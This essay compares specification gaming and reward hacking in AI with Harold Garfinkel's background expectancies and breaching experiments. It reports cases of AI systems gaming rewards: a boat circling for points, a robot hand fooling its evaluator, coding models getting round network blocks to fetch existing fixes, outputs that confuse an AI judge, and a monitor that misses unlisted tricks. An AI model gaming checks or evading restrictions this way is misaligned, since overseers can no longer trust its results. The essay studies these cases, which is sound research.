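# Specification gaming and Garfinkel's background expectancies: explanation or redescription?

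## What is specification gaming, and what are background expectancies?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task while defeating the purpose of that objective. The term comes from artificial intelligence research, where designers specify an objective, usually as a score, and a learning system searches for ways to raise the score. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel used the term "background expectancies" for the assumptions that people rely on, without noticing, to make sense of one another's actions, and that they hold one another to. Both terms concern the gap between what an instruction states and what a person needs in order to follow it properly, so Garfinkel's idea might explain the behaviour that AI researchers have found.

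The best-known example of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that the company's researchers trained to play it. Most people who play the game take the goal to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The program steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a wide circle, timing its turns to knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, ran into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The program is nearly ten years old and has little in common with current language models, though teachers still use the example, as in Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), which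 sets it for class discussion.

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology*, Garfinkel (1967) reported an exchange between one of his students and a woman in the student's car pool. She mentioned that she had had a flat tyre on the way to work the day before. The student asked, "What do you mean, you had a flat tire?" She looked stunned for a moment and then turned hostile. "A flat tire is a flat tire," she said. She added that she had meant nothing special and called the question crazy.

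### How the boat came to circle

OpenAI's program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and is adjusted so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. Many repetitions produce a policy, a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. The designers' purposes affect this process only through what they build into it, above all the reward. In CoastRunners the reward was the game's score, the program could score more in the lagoon than by following the course, and the training worked as it should. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) argue in *Specification gaming* that the fault in such cases generally lies in how people specified the task, and that the learning algorithm has done what they built it to do.

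A score of this kind is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that designers optimise a system for, as distinct from what they want from it. Proxies are hard to avoid. OpenAI says it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what one wants an agent (any system that acts in an environment) to do, so people fall back on things they can easily measure. In CoastRunners, OpenAI's researchers took over the score from a game for human players and assumed it would reflect the "informal goal" of finishing. The lagoon full of reappearing targets presumably caused no trouble for human players, because people who sit down to a boat race mean to race. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, which designers give along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. The points did function that way, but by OpenAI's account nobody had added them for the program's benefit.

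Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around sixty examples of specification gaming by 2020. In one of them, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks. Many authors call this reward hacking. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, a 2024 survey, treats the two terms as interchangeable, while *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) defines reward hacking as gaining high reward by exploiting a misspecified reward. The term "reward hacking" is worth keeping for the narrower case, in which the stated objective is a reward or score that people use to train or test a system. The boat and the Lego arm are then examples of both specification gaming and reward hacking.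 A schoolchild who copies a classmate's homework, Krakovna and colleagues' human example, is gaming a specification but not reward hacking, because no AI system is being trained or tested.

Some surprising solutions count as gaming and others as merely clever. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol, played a move in their second game (Move 37) that no expert had expected and that proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put that move and the flipped Lego block on a single spectrum of surprising solutions, and they concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the rest. The score can't separate them, because both solutions did well by the stated objective. One has to know what people play Go for and what they stack blocks for. Calling a solution "gaming" therefore already depends on an observer's knowledge of the activity's purpose, which is the sort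 of knowledge that Garfinkel studied.

### What the flat tyre brought out

Garfinkel (1917–2011) was an American sociologist who taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, and founded ethnomethodology. This is the study of the methods people use to make their actions recognisable to one another and so keep social life orderly. He took from the Austrian philosopher Alfred Schutz the idea that everyday life rests on an attitude in which people suspend doubt about whether things are as they appear. Garfinkel studied this attitude by disturbing it to see what people would do.

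Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, gives an example of what ethnomethodologists look for. When doctors in Britain refused to use an expensive new computerised system for patient records, the researchers Christian Heath and Paul Luff examined the paper notes the doctors preferred. A typical note gave the complaint, diagnosis and treatment, in that order, in two or three lines. A doctor who did not take a complaint seriously could put it in quotation marks, or write a trivial treatment beneath a serious complaint, and the next doctor to read the card would understand. The new records were more complete but left no room for such signals, and the doctors found them meaningless. The order and spacing of the old notes had conveyed information that was not in any description of what a medical record should contain.

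The woman in the car pool relied on expectations of the same sort. She assumed her listener would know what sort of trouble a flat tyre is, why she would mention it to someone who shares the drive to work, and that the remark called for sympathy or a story in return. Garfinkel observes that an overhearer often cannot tell what such remarks mean without knowing something about the speaker's life and purposes, the occasion, the conversation so far, or the two people's relationship. He calls such features "seen but unnoticed", because people act on them without hesitation but could not say beforehand what they were acting on. The term "background expectancies" appears in his *Studies of the routine grounds of everyday activities*, reprinted in 1972, which presents everyday attitudes as made up of countless such expectancies.

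Her anger shows that her expectation was more than a forecast. People are surprised when a forecast fails, but the woman also complained. If the unstated part of her remark had been only a habit, she should have spelled it out when asked. Instead, she treated the request as an offence. Garfinkel concludes that these features of talk are "sanctioned", meaning that people require them of each other as the condition on which anyone may claim to know what he is talking about, and when somebody departs from them, the others immediately try to put matters right. Background expectancies are in this sense morally enforced. Twenty-three students, told to give no sign that their questions were unusual, reported twenty-five conversations, including the one about the flat tyre. Such deliberate violations of an unstated expectation are known as breaching exercises. Garfinkel prints what he calls typical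 excerpts from the students' own accounts, which are good evidence that people can react this way but not of how often they do.

### One reading, three claims

The two cases suggest that specification gaming arises from background knowledge that people leave unstated. The people who set the boat its task never said "finish the race" because no human racer needs to be told. The woman in the car pool left the background unstated for the same reason. Her listener only pretended not to share it, while the system controlling the boat actually lacked it.

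Krakovna and colleagues come close to this in engineering terms when they write that the false assumptions in a task specification are mostly "details that simply never occurred to the designer". The fit is imperfect because some of their examples depend on facts about the world, such as software bugs or the physics of a simulator, and people don't hold one another to a bug that nobody knew about. The reading therefore fits the boat better than it fits a program that exploits an arithmetic error.

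No published work seems to apply ethnomethodology to reward hacking, so the reading here is a reconstruction from Garfinkel's writings. The closest work from the social sciences, *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), draws on criminology instead, arguing that ten years of research on reward hacking have produced no theory of when and why it happens. The paper uses criminological theories as sources of hypotheses and ways of measuring, and states that it does not regard machines as offenders. Garfinkel's concepts need the same caution when applied to machines, because he developed them by observing people who could take offence.

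The reading also runs together several claims that could be true or false separately.

The *incompleteness claim* is that no specification can state everything its correct application relies on. Suppose OpenAI had added a large reward for crossing the finish line. The designers would have meant crossing it once, in the right direction, after going round the whole course, but a program might still collect the reward by shuttling back and forth across the line. Another rule could forbid that, and according to the claim, that rule would also rely on something unstated. The claim applies to instructions whoever receives them, so it cannot by itself explain what the boat did. Human players had the same scoring system and the same lagoon, and OpenAI assumes that the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. An incomplete specification makes gaming possible, but some further difference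 between the program and people has to explain why the program gamed the score when most people would not.

The *missing-background claim* offers such a difference, namely that a system games because it lacks the expectations that people share. This is hard to dispute as a description of the 2016 program, which learned from a score that contained nothing about what races are for. Two of OpenAI's proposed remedies amount to supplying the background without writing it out. The program could imitate recordings of human players, or it could train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward function, in which finishing counts because it usually does in such games. But OpenAI noted that a program trained on many racing games might learn that driving off the road matters little, and then apply that lesson in a setting where doing so has serious consequences.

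Attributing this claim to Garfinkel is somewhat strained. It treats expectancies as knowledge that an individual has or lacks, whereas for Rawls the whole point of his work is that they are methods people use together, in a situation, to make what they are doing recognisable to each other. On her account, a worker's routine explains little until we know how the worker recognises when to use it. A program might store any number of correct sentences about boat racing without taking part in a shared practice of this kind.

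That leads to the *accountability claim*, that a system games because it is not held, or does not hold itself, to expectations it can recognise. Accountability here means that other people can demand that one's actions be recognisable, and justifiable, as a proper instance of what one claims to be doing. A person who circled in the lagoon with friends looking on would soon have to explain himself. He could say that he was after the high score, or that he was fooling about, and his friends could accept that or tell him to get on with the race. The program faced no such demand and received only a score, which kept rising. OpenAI thought that a very small amount of evaluative feedback from people might have stopped the circling, which sounds like a minimal form of accountability. But feedback can itself become a score to maximise. Krakovna and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was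 supposed to grasp an object but learned instead to hover between the object and the camera. The human evaluator thought it had succeeded, so the training rewarded the appearance of a grasp.

Suppose a program trained on the same CoastRunners score but also knew boat racing thoroughly and could say correctly what the race was for. If gaming comes from missing background, this program should finish the course, or at least circle much less. If it comes from missing accountability, the program should keep circling until someone's objection changes what it does. The incompleteness claim is compatible with either outcome, because the specification has the same gap in both cases. The real 2016 program does not show whether missing background or missing accountability is responsible, because it had no knowledge of racing and nobody to answer to. Testing one claim against the other requires a system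 that can describe the purpose of its task.

This reading raises two questions. The first is whether it explains anything. Engineers already have a good account of the boat, which is that the score was a poor proxy and training was effective at raising it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* starts from the same boat and works out mathematically when one reward function can safely stand in for another. If Garfinkel's vocabulary adds no expectations about where gaming will occur or what will reduce it, then it only renames a known phenomenon.

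The other question is whether an optimiser resembles a person who bends a rule. A schoolchild who copies homework knows what homework is for and would rather the teacher did not find out. The boat circled where its builders could see it, and nothing in OpenAI's description suggests that it would have behaved differently if nobody had been watching.

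## What happened when Garfinkel had people break unstated expectations?

Garfinkel had his students upset people's expectations on purpose, whereas the program in CoastRunners did so without anyone intending it to. He asked what one could do to an orderly activity to cause trouble, while sociologists usually ask what keeps it orderly. His main report is a 1963 paper, "A Conception of, and Experiments with, 'Trust' as a Condition of Stable Concerted Actions", which Andrei Korbut translated into Russian in full as Garfinkel (2009), *Концепция и экспериментальные исследования «доверия» как условия стабильных согласованных действий*. The paper starts with games, whose rules are few and known to every player.

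### Moving the other player's mark

Sixty-seven students each played ticktacktoe (noughts and crosses) with three or more people and reported 253 plays in total. The other players ranged from five-year-olds to middle-aged or older adults, and from the student's family members to strangers. The student invited the other person to go first. After the person made a mark, the student erased it, moved it to another cell, and made their own mark, while trying not to hint that this was odd. Afterwards the student wrote down what the person had said and done, and how the person had interpreted the move.

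Almost everyone (95 percent) reacted to the move as unusual. About half asked for or demanded an explanation, and another quarter accused or criticised the student. Nearly three-quarters thought the student was playing wrongly, while 8 percent thought the mistake was their own. Some retaliated by spoiling the game in turn, reasoning that if the student could play at will, so could they.

Garfinkel then sorted the players by what they took the move to be. About one in eight treated it as a new game, or a new way of playing the old one. Rather under half stopped treating the activity as ticktacktoe but had no other game to put in its place. They thought the student was joking or running a test, or had some private purpose, such as a veiled sexual advance or a comment on their stupidity. The remaining four in ten thought they were still playing ticktacktoe and that the student was cheating.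 How disturbed people were differed sharply between these groups:

| What the player took the move to be | Little or no disturbance | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new game | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| A joke, a trick or some unknown game | 31% | 40% | 29% |
| Cheating at ticktacktoe | 19% | 31% | 50% |

Garfinkel's explanation is that people try to "normalise" a senseless event, that is, to see it as an instance of something that could properly happen. A player can do this by deciding that the move belongs to a new game, but a player who keeps to the rules of ticktacktoe has to fit the move into rules that don't allow it. Garfinkel adds that knowing the other player has broken a rule doesn't help as long as one keeps trying to play the game.

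The association is strong, but the cause is less certain. The same student reports supplied both the player's reading of the move and the player's degree of disturbance, and someone already upset may be quicker to call a move cheating. The disturbance scale, as printed, also counts surprise, bewilderment, suspicion and even laughter towards severe disturbance but leaves out anger, so it measures how disconcerted people were rather than how hostile they became.

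Garfinkel also says the disturbance did not depend on age, sex or how well the players knew each other. His figures support this for acquaintance, with 33 percent of strangers and 33 percent of family members severely disturbed. They are less convincing for age. He found that 49 percent of children aged eleven and under were severely disturbed, compared with 28 percent of young adults, and his own test of the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Elsewhere in the paper he says the exercise bewildered children far more reliably than adults.

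### Basic rules, preference rules and trust

To explain why this move caused such trouble, Garfinkel separated the rules that make an activity what it is from the rules for doing it well. He identified the first kind by what players expect of one another. I expect to choose among the permitted moves whatever my own interests may be, I expect the same of you, and I expect that you expect it of me. Garfinkel called these the constitutive expectancies, and a rule to which players attach all three is a basic rule. Jarske (2016), in *Social Beings and Social Actions*, quotes Garfinkel's wording of the first expectation, which holds "regardless of his desires, circumstances, plans, interests, or consequences of choice". She argues that the third expectation distinguishes doing something together from merely behaving alike side by side.

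Preference rules concern which of the moves allowed by the basic rules are effective, elegant or customary, and a player is free to ignore them. Watson (2009), in *Constitutive Practices and Garfinkel's Notion of Trust*, illustrates the distinction with mixed doubles in tennis. The basic rules permit a player to hit the ball hard and straight at an opponent's body, but in club play people prefer that a man not do this to a woman on the other side. If he does, the umpire will not rule against the shot. The others may think badly of him, but they know that he has played a tennis shot. A breach of a basic rule, by contrast, leaves people unsure what has happened.

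A rule's content doesn't determine which kind it is. In ordinary chess the pieces keep their colour throughout, and players don't regard this as a matter of taste. But Garfinkel mentions a variant by F. R. Kling, "Chess with Traitors", in which a player can announce that certain enemy pieces have changed sides. He also describes a game related to ticktacktoe in which each player has only three marks and can erase one and place it elsewhere. Since people do play games with movable marks, it was reasonable for some players to take the student's move for a new game.

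Trust, in Garfinkel's sense, is compliance with these expectancies. People trust one another when they treat the basic rules as binding on everyone present and as defining what each move counts as. This has little to do with thinking someone honest or kind. Watson describes it as trusting only that the others are committed to this practice, competent at it, and trust the same of you. Turowetz and Rawls (2021), in *The Development of Garfinkel's "Trust" Argument from 1947 to 1967*, stress the moral side of the idea, describing trust conditions as a minimum of equality and reciprocity without which people cannot make sense of each other. The ticktacktoe figures on acquaintance fit this account fairly well. If trust meant confidence in a person's character, an odd move should have unsettled people more, or perhaps less, when it came from a brother than from a stranger, but it made no clear difference.

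Players can treat a rule as basic even if nobody has ever stated it. In another version of the exercise, which Michael Lynch describes in *Garfinkel's Praxeological “Experiments”* (2024), the student put a mark across the line between two squares. Opponents regularly responded by invoking a rule against this that nobody had stated before the game. Garfinkel reports that some players told the student not to be silly and to put the mark in a square, while others asked what game this was supposed to be. He takes the second response as a sign that these players found the move senseless, which is worse than ambiguous because they had no set of possible meanings to choose from.

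Garfinkel tried something similar at chess. Before making his move, he would swap matching pieces on the board, which left the position unchanged. His opponents tried to stop him and demanded to know what he was up to. They were unsure whether the swap was legal but insisted that it was not, and before the next game they made him promise not to do it again. They did not change their minds when he asked which rule forbade it or pointed out that it had not affected his chances of winning, but they could not explain to their own satisfaction what was wrong with it.

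This matters for specification gaming because designers also tend to state a requirement only after a system has violated it. OpenAI's researchers had no reason to write "do not circle in the lagoon" until they saw the boat do so. The chess players' reactions show that a late objection can be sincere, and that the expectation may have been in force all along. But if people are allowed to state a rule after the event, they can claim that any result they dislike broke one. The ticktacktoe results avoid this problem because so many people objected immediately and independently. A designer who is the only one to dislike a solution has much weaker grounds for saying that it violated a shared expectation.

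### Asking people what they meant

Garfinkel's work on games was preparation for asking whether everyday life has basic rules too. One of his tests was the clarification exercise, which produced the exchange about the flat tyre. It targeted the assumption that two people's differences in background don't matter for the purpose at hand, so each can leave things unsaid and rely on the other to fill them in.

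Most of the replies that Garfinkel printed were hostile. When a man waved and asked "How are you?", the student asked whether he meant health, finances, school work or peace of mind. The man went red and said he had only been trying to be polite and didn't give a damn. A husband remarked that all these old films had the same iron bedstead in them. His wife asked whether he meant all old films, some of them, or just the ones he had seen. When she asked him again to be specific, he told her to drop dead. One student's fiancée answered his questions for about a minute and a half as if they were reasonable. Then she began to ask why he was questioning her, grew visibly agitated, told him to stop and hid her face behind a magazine.

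Several of the targets said outright that the questioner already knew the answer. One man, who had only warned his friend that they would be late, said, "Everyone understands my statements and you should be no exception!" He complained because he took his friend to be a competent person who was refusing to use what he knew. The fiancée's patience suggests that people will explain themselves, at least for a while, to someone who really doesn't understand.

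One husband asked his wife whether she had sent out his shirts, and she pressed him on which shirts he meant and what he meant by "sending out". He was puzzled, then angry, and finally escaped by treating the exchange as a joke, putting his question to her in tiny steps that allowed only yes or no. She thought he had wrecked the experiment. Garfinkel had seen the same escape in ticktacktoe, where people who decided they were doing something other than playing the game suffered less.

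Garfinkel therefore tried to create a situation that his subjects could not easily dismiss. He used 28 premedical students, who had a strong interest in medical admissions, and gave them little time and no one to confer with. In a three-hour session, they heard a fabricated recording of a medical school admission interview, which they were led to believe was real. The applicant was boorish and evasive, and the students criticised him freely. Garfinkel then told them that the school had admitted him, that its interviewer and six psychiatrists admired him, and that nearly all the other students agreed. Twenty-five of the 28 believed it. Seven never found a way to reconcile the verdict with what they had heard and were badly distressed. Twenty-two showed marked relief when Garfinkel revealed the deception.

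Breaking a seemingly minor expectation can cause a lot of trouble. Garfinkel found that saying "hello" at the end of a conversation, or standing almost against the other person during a casual one, could provoke anxiety, indignation and demands for an explanation. In another exercise Watson mentions, students tried to bargain in shops with fixed prices. Garfinkel admitted to being taken aback by the apparently endless variety of actions that had this effect.

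This evidence is limited because students gathered it as homework, with only spoken instructions and no supervision, and wrote it up as anecdotes. Garfinkel preferred to call the everyday procedures demonstrations, and *Garfinkel's Praxeological “Experiments”* reports that in 1992 he told a visitor to his seminar that he never called them experiments. They show that people will defend unstated expectations, often fiercely, but they don't show when people would let a breach pass.

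### What carries over to a machine

A student has to know an expectation to pick it out and breach it. She breaks it to bring it into view, keeping a straight face while she does so. She also remains subject to it. In another exercise, students behaved at home like polite lodgers, and when their families lost their tempers, many of the students got angry too and slipped back into their usual ways. An optimiser, meaning a system that search or training has shaped to raise a score, may neither know the expectation nor aim to expose it, as was the case with the boat in the lagoon.

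Jarske describes a closer human parallel. She was playing cards with friends and had misunderstood one of the rules, so the turns kept going round but the game got nowhere. Nobody noticed for some time, because everyone assumed everyone else was playing by the rules. She had broken a basic rule without knowing it, as the boat did if racing has a basic rule about completing the course. But she was trying to play the same game as her friends, so a word from them would probably have corrected the mistake. OpenAI's program had no such aim for a correction to appeal to.

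Another difference follows from the definition of a basic rule. People follow such a rule whatever the consequences for themselves, while reinforcement learning strengthens actions according to a consequence, the reward. Suppose the designers had deducted points for circling. The program might still have circled wherever the targets earned more points than the penalty took away. The designers would have seen the rule against circling as basic, but in training it would have worked as a preference rule with a penalty for breaking it. They could instead have changed the game so that the boat was unable to turn round, which would have prevented circling without giving the program an expectation. The reward alone therefore gives a program nothing like a ticktacktoe player's expectancies, though training may still leave it with habits of following a rule even when breaking the rule would earn more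 reward.

The onlookers' role carries over most easily to specification gaming. Faced with a surprising solution, people have much the same choices as Garfinkel's subjects. They can accept it as a new way of playing, as Go players came to accept Move 37, laugh at it, or call it cheating. Their reaction is evidence of what they had taken for granted, just as an opponent's protest was in ticktacktoe. In that sense, a gaming system can serve as an unplanned breaching exercise, and a designer can learn from it which expectations the specification left out. We learn about the people who wrote the specification this way, but not yet why the system behaved as it did.

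Garfinkel limited how far one can argue from games to everyday life. He thought their structures so different that calling everyday norms "rules of the game" is only a figure of speech. A game ends at a point known beforehand, and people seldom revise their opinion of who won. Players know the basic rules before they begin, and playing does not change them. They can also walk away, and many of the adults who played ticktacktoe did so without damaging their relations with the student. Watson calls games "encapsulated episodes", which are largely sealed off from their surroundings, while everyday events lack such clear boundaries and depend on what came before.

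One of these differences bears directly on optimisers. According to Garfinkel, a player who stays within a game's basic rules may pursue the most efficient strategy available, and others can still see what he is playing. He suspected, though he said he could not prove it, that only a player's ingenuity or whim limits such efficiency in games, but that institutions also limit it in practical affairs, where someone who insisted on strict calculation would disrupt the dealings he was trying to conduct. CoastRunners is a lenient case because it is a game. A person who circled the lagoon for points could claim to have found a better way to play, and some players would agree, but nobody would agree that an office assistant had found a better way to clear a backlog of complaints by deleting them.

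## Why can the background not simply be written into the specification?

When a system games an objective, its designers can add what they left out. OpenAI's researchers could have deducted points for circling, and an office could tell its assistant that deleting a complaint does not count as answering it. Designers could eventually finish this work if background expectancies were a long list of such points, but Garfinkel argued in the opening chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* that there is no such list. His evidence came from two writing tasks.

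### Writing out a conversation

Garfinkel asked students to write down a short everyday conversation on the left side of a sheet and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. In one example, a husband tells his wife that Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter that day without being picked up. The right-hand column explains that Dana is their four-year-old son, that the husband was driving him home from nursery school, and that until then the boy had always needed lifting to reach the meter. The wife then asks whether he took Dana to the record store. She had inferred from the penny that the two of them stopped somewhere together, and she knew her husband had been to the record store, so she wanted to know if Dana was with him there.

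The students filled in the left side quickly. They found the right side far harder, and many asked how much Garfinkel wanted them to write. He kept demanding more accuracy and clarity. In the end he told them to assume that he would know what the couple had talked about only from a literal reading of what the students had written. They gave up, complaining that the task was impossible.

Whenever Garfinkel persuaded a student that a passage was still unclear, the student's clarification brought in further matters that needed explaining. He attributes the students' complaints to this, and not to the sheer length of the task. For instance, writing that the boy had always needed lifting raises the question of why anyone would tell his mother so. The answer involves how parents follow a child's growth, and that needs explaining too.

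Garfinkel judged whether a passage was clear enough, and a determined reader can find fault with any sentence. The first draft of the right-hand column would have been clear enough for almost any real reader. The exercise therefore shows that the task is impossible when the reader contributes no understanding of his own. People are hardly ever such readers, but training on a score, as in CoastRunners, comes much closer to that condition.

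### Two coders and 1,582 folders

The other task was part of ordinary research. Garfinkel and his co-workers wanted to know what criteria the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, used to select applicants for treatment. Two graduate students went through 1,582 clinic folders and used a coding sheet to record each applicant's progress from first contact onwards. Researchers usually check such work by comparing the coders' answers, and treat agreement as a reason to believe the results. Garfinkel looked at how the coders arrived at their answers.

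He found that they relied on their knowledge of how the clinic worked, although the coding was supposed to produce that knowledge. They consulted it most deliberately when they wanted to be sure they had coded what really happened, whether or not the folder was ambiguous. To fit a folder to an instruction, they used considerations that Garfinkel labels "et cetera", "unless" and "let it pass". Roughly, a coder extends an instruction to similar cases it doesn't mention, makes an exception it doesn't provide for, or accepts a fit that is close enough. He calls this practice ad hocing. For example, a coder might have to record whether an applicant had an intake interview when the folder contains only a note that a doctor spoke to her for ten minutes in a corridor. Someone who knows the clinic will see at once whether that was the interview, but the instruction won't settle it.

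Garfinkel reports that the coders relied on ad hocing to see how the instructions applied to the folder in front of them, not out of sloppiness. Making the instructions as definite as possible therefore did not remove the practice, and trying to suppress it while still expecting the instructions to have a clear meaning left the coders bewildered. He compares complaining about ad hocing to complaining that the walls block the view of what is holding up the roof.

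Researchers can object that careful coding manuals do raise agreement between coders. Garfinkel's answer is that two coders who know the same clinic may agree because they make the same unstated judgements, so their agreement can't show that the written instructions produced the result. Researchers can also object that two students in one clinic are weak evidence for a claim about all instructions. That objection stands, and his general conclusion depends more on his argument than on the number of cases.

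### An operation, not a list

Garfinkel writes that the proper image of a common understanding is "an operation rather than a common intersection of overlapping sets". He rejects the view that the husband and wife understand one another because they share a great many beliefs, which people never manage to write down in full. The wife need not have held any belief about pennies and record stores before her husband spoke. She worked out what he meant from the remark, the time of day and what she knew of his errands, and he could see what she was asking. The sentences in the right-hand column are what a student can write down after the couple have done this work.

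The phrase "unstated expectancies" is therefore a little misleading, since it suggests that the expectancies already exist as sentences and only need to be stated. If Garfinkel is right, a designer who adds a clause to a specification removes a particular misunderstanding, but somebody still has to work out how the new clause, like the others, applies to each case.

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein had made a similar point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and believes he is going on in the same way. His teacher could give him a second rule for applying the first, such as "take the same step every time", but he might apply that in his own way too and need a third. If following a rule always required a further rule, nobody could follow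 one. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule without interpreting it, which people show in what they do in actual cases.

Reward functions are subject to the regress too, even though a computer applies them. The CoastRunners score was a complete specification in the sense that it gave an exact number for every turn round the lagoon and nobody had to interpret anything. But the score was a proxy, and fitting a proxy to a purpose takes the kind of judgement the clinic coders made. Designers make that judgement when they choose a score, which then applies to situations they never considered.

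### A reward patched twice

If the background were a list, patching a reward should gradually eliminate the ways of gaming it. Coding models offer a good test because their developers write patches and report what happens next. These models practise on bugs from real open-source projects. The model receives a version of the project from before the fix and earns its reward if its changed version passes the tests. The project's own developers have already fixed the bug, so the answer may still be in the history that git, the version-control program, keeps with the code.

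The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes how the developers first took the standard precaution of removing the branches, tags and outside links through which a model could find later changes. As training went on, the model began to reconnect its copy to GitHub, which hosts the projects, or to download the history with other tools. A coding model has good reasons to use the network, such as reading documentation and installing packages, so the developers did not cut it off entirely. They blocked any command that combined a link to a repository with a word such as "git" or "curl" that indicates network access, and sent the model a message explaining what was prohibited. After inspecting the model's attempts by hand, they reported that this had "effectively eliminated" the hacking.

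The instruction behind both patches is roughly "don't look up the answer". Working engineers would find this rule strange, because a sensible engineer downloads the official repair if it is already public. Looking it up is cheating only because the task is an exercise, and no list of commands captures this. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of how coding models get round such tasks, notes that the same git commands are common in ordinary work, so anyone who grades the transcripts has to judge what the model was using them for. The second patch also leaves a loophole, at least in theory, because a newer release of the same package may contain the repair, and a command that installs it need not mention the repository.

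The company's researchers later returned to the problem with another model. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) calls cleaned histories and restricted network access "insufficient on their own". In 4 percent of the attempts the team reviewed, the model had retrieved an artefact of the existing solution, and those attempts passed the tests 72 percent of the time, against 60 percent overall. The team then added a monitor that penalises suspicious patterns of behaviour. At intervals during training, an automated reviewer reads fresh attempts and adds any recurring new trick to the monitor's list. Across three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed the tests while triggering the monitor averaged 28.57 percent without this treatment and 0.56 percent with it. But these figures came from the monitor itself, so any trick not yet on its list would have counted as honest work.

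The team's explanation is close to Garfinkel's. They describe intent as "underspecified by nature" and say that people often cannot state everything they expect until a counterexample exposes an omission. Their remedy also fits his account, because it amounts to giving the specification a permanent "et cetera". They have stopped trying to finish the list and have arranged for a reviewer to keep extending it.

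Other patches have worked. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes a program rewarded for reaching unfamiliar screens in Pokémon Red. It stayed in the first town, where animated water and flowers kept producing slightly new images. Its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the program then explored beyond the town. In *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, a system in training learned to fill its answers with complicated code that confused the language model judging them. The researchers report that adding a general style check prevented further hacking.

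The incompleteness claim is that a patched specification still relies on something it doesn't state. These cases would refute it only if it meant that every patch fails. The *Gaia2* repair is a good example. The researchers asked the judge to assess style instead of listing forbidden strings, and left it to decide how the word "style" applied to the case.

### Loopholes that regulators had closed

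Laws and contracts have the same problem on a larger scale. Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not cover everything that may happen, and regulators amend rules for decades as firms find loopholes in them. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used this history to test whether a language model trained for reward would find the same loopholes.

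The SocioHack benchmark consists of 72 simulated settings. Thirty-two reconstruct real rules, such as airline ticket contracts and American drug-patent law, as they stood before amendments closed known loopholes. Another twenty contain planted loopholes, and the last twenty retell those settings in invented worlds. The model reads the rules and the scoring scheme and writes a plan in prose, without being asked to look for loopholes. A second language model translates the plan into actions, works out their consequences under fixed rules and awards a score. Plans that score well relative to the others in the batch earn more reward, with extra for beating the best score so far. When a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a patch against it to the rules, and any later plan that violates a patch earns nothing.

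The researchers then counted how many of the real amendments, or of the planted loopholes' known patches, corresponded to something the model had exploited. They compared reinforcement learning with three methods that leave the model's parameters unchanged:

| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 51.95% | 52.10% |
| Sampling many plans at once | 53.75% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
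| Prompting again after each patch | 42.81% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search over plans | 53.44% | 52.39% | 59.49% |

Reinforcement learning scored highest on the real rules, but it beat sampling many plans by less than eight percentage points. It did not score highest on either of the other sets. Much of the ability to find loopholes was evidently there before this training. The model's training data may have described some of the real loopholes, which were public knowledge, but that can hardly explain the results in the invented worlds.

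Matching also takes judgement. In the airline setting, a traveller scores by reaching the destination cheaply, and one trained plan matched nine of ten amendments. It included hidden-city ticketing, which means booking a connecting flight through the place one wants to reach and skipping the last leg. It also included carrying only hand luggage and comparing fuel surcharges. Most passengers do these last two things innocently. Hand luggage is part of a loophole only for someone who plans to leave the journey early, because checked bags would travel on without him. Liu and colleagues used a language model to decide such matches, and its decisions agreed with those of human annotators on 93 of 100 sampled pairs.

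Five of the settings ran for 100 rounds of exploiting and patching. The drug-patent rules received 58 patches against 64 loopholes, and the airline rules 54 against 65. Many patches forbade a visible feature of an exploit but left its mechanism alone, so later plans often kept the mechanism and complied with the new wording. We would expect this from Garfinkel's argument when a text keeps growing by clauses. It isn't proof, because a language model wrote the patches and a good legislative drafter might have targeted the mechanism. The patches did have some effect. In four of the five settings, the best scores came early and then declined, and by the last round the share of plans that passed was zero in four settings and 17 percent in the airline one.

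The choice of cases limits what SocioHack can show about incompleteness in general. Each real regulation was chosen because people had already found a loophole in it, and the researchers made sure that the other settings contained one too. The results show that a model can find gaps where they exist, but they don't show whether some rules have none.

### Specifications that work

Some rules do seem to have no background. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by stated rules of inference. A correctly built checker cannot be tricked into accepting an invalid step. Similarly, a program that is rewarded for winning at chess, and can make only legal moves, will learn to play well. Dharna and colleagues count chess and Go among the triumphs of this kind of training. If Garfinkel's argument applied to every specification in the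 same way, these successes would be hard to explain.

The reply is that people have arranged the surroundings so that the specification needs to cover little. A proof checker establishes that a proof proves the formal statement it was given, but not that the statement expresses what the mathematician meant. Someone may mistakenly write a theorem about numbers that are both greater than ten and less than five. No such numbers exist, so anything is true of them, and the checker will rightly accept a proof of whatever the theorem asserts about them. Only a reader who knows what the theorem was for will notice that it is worthless.

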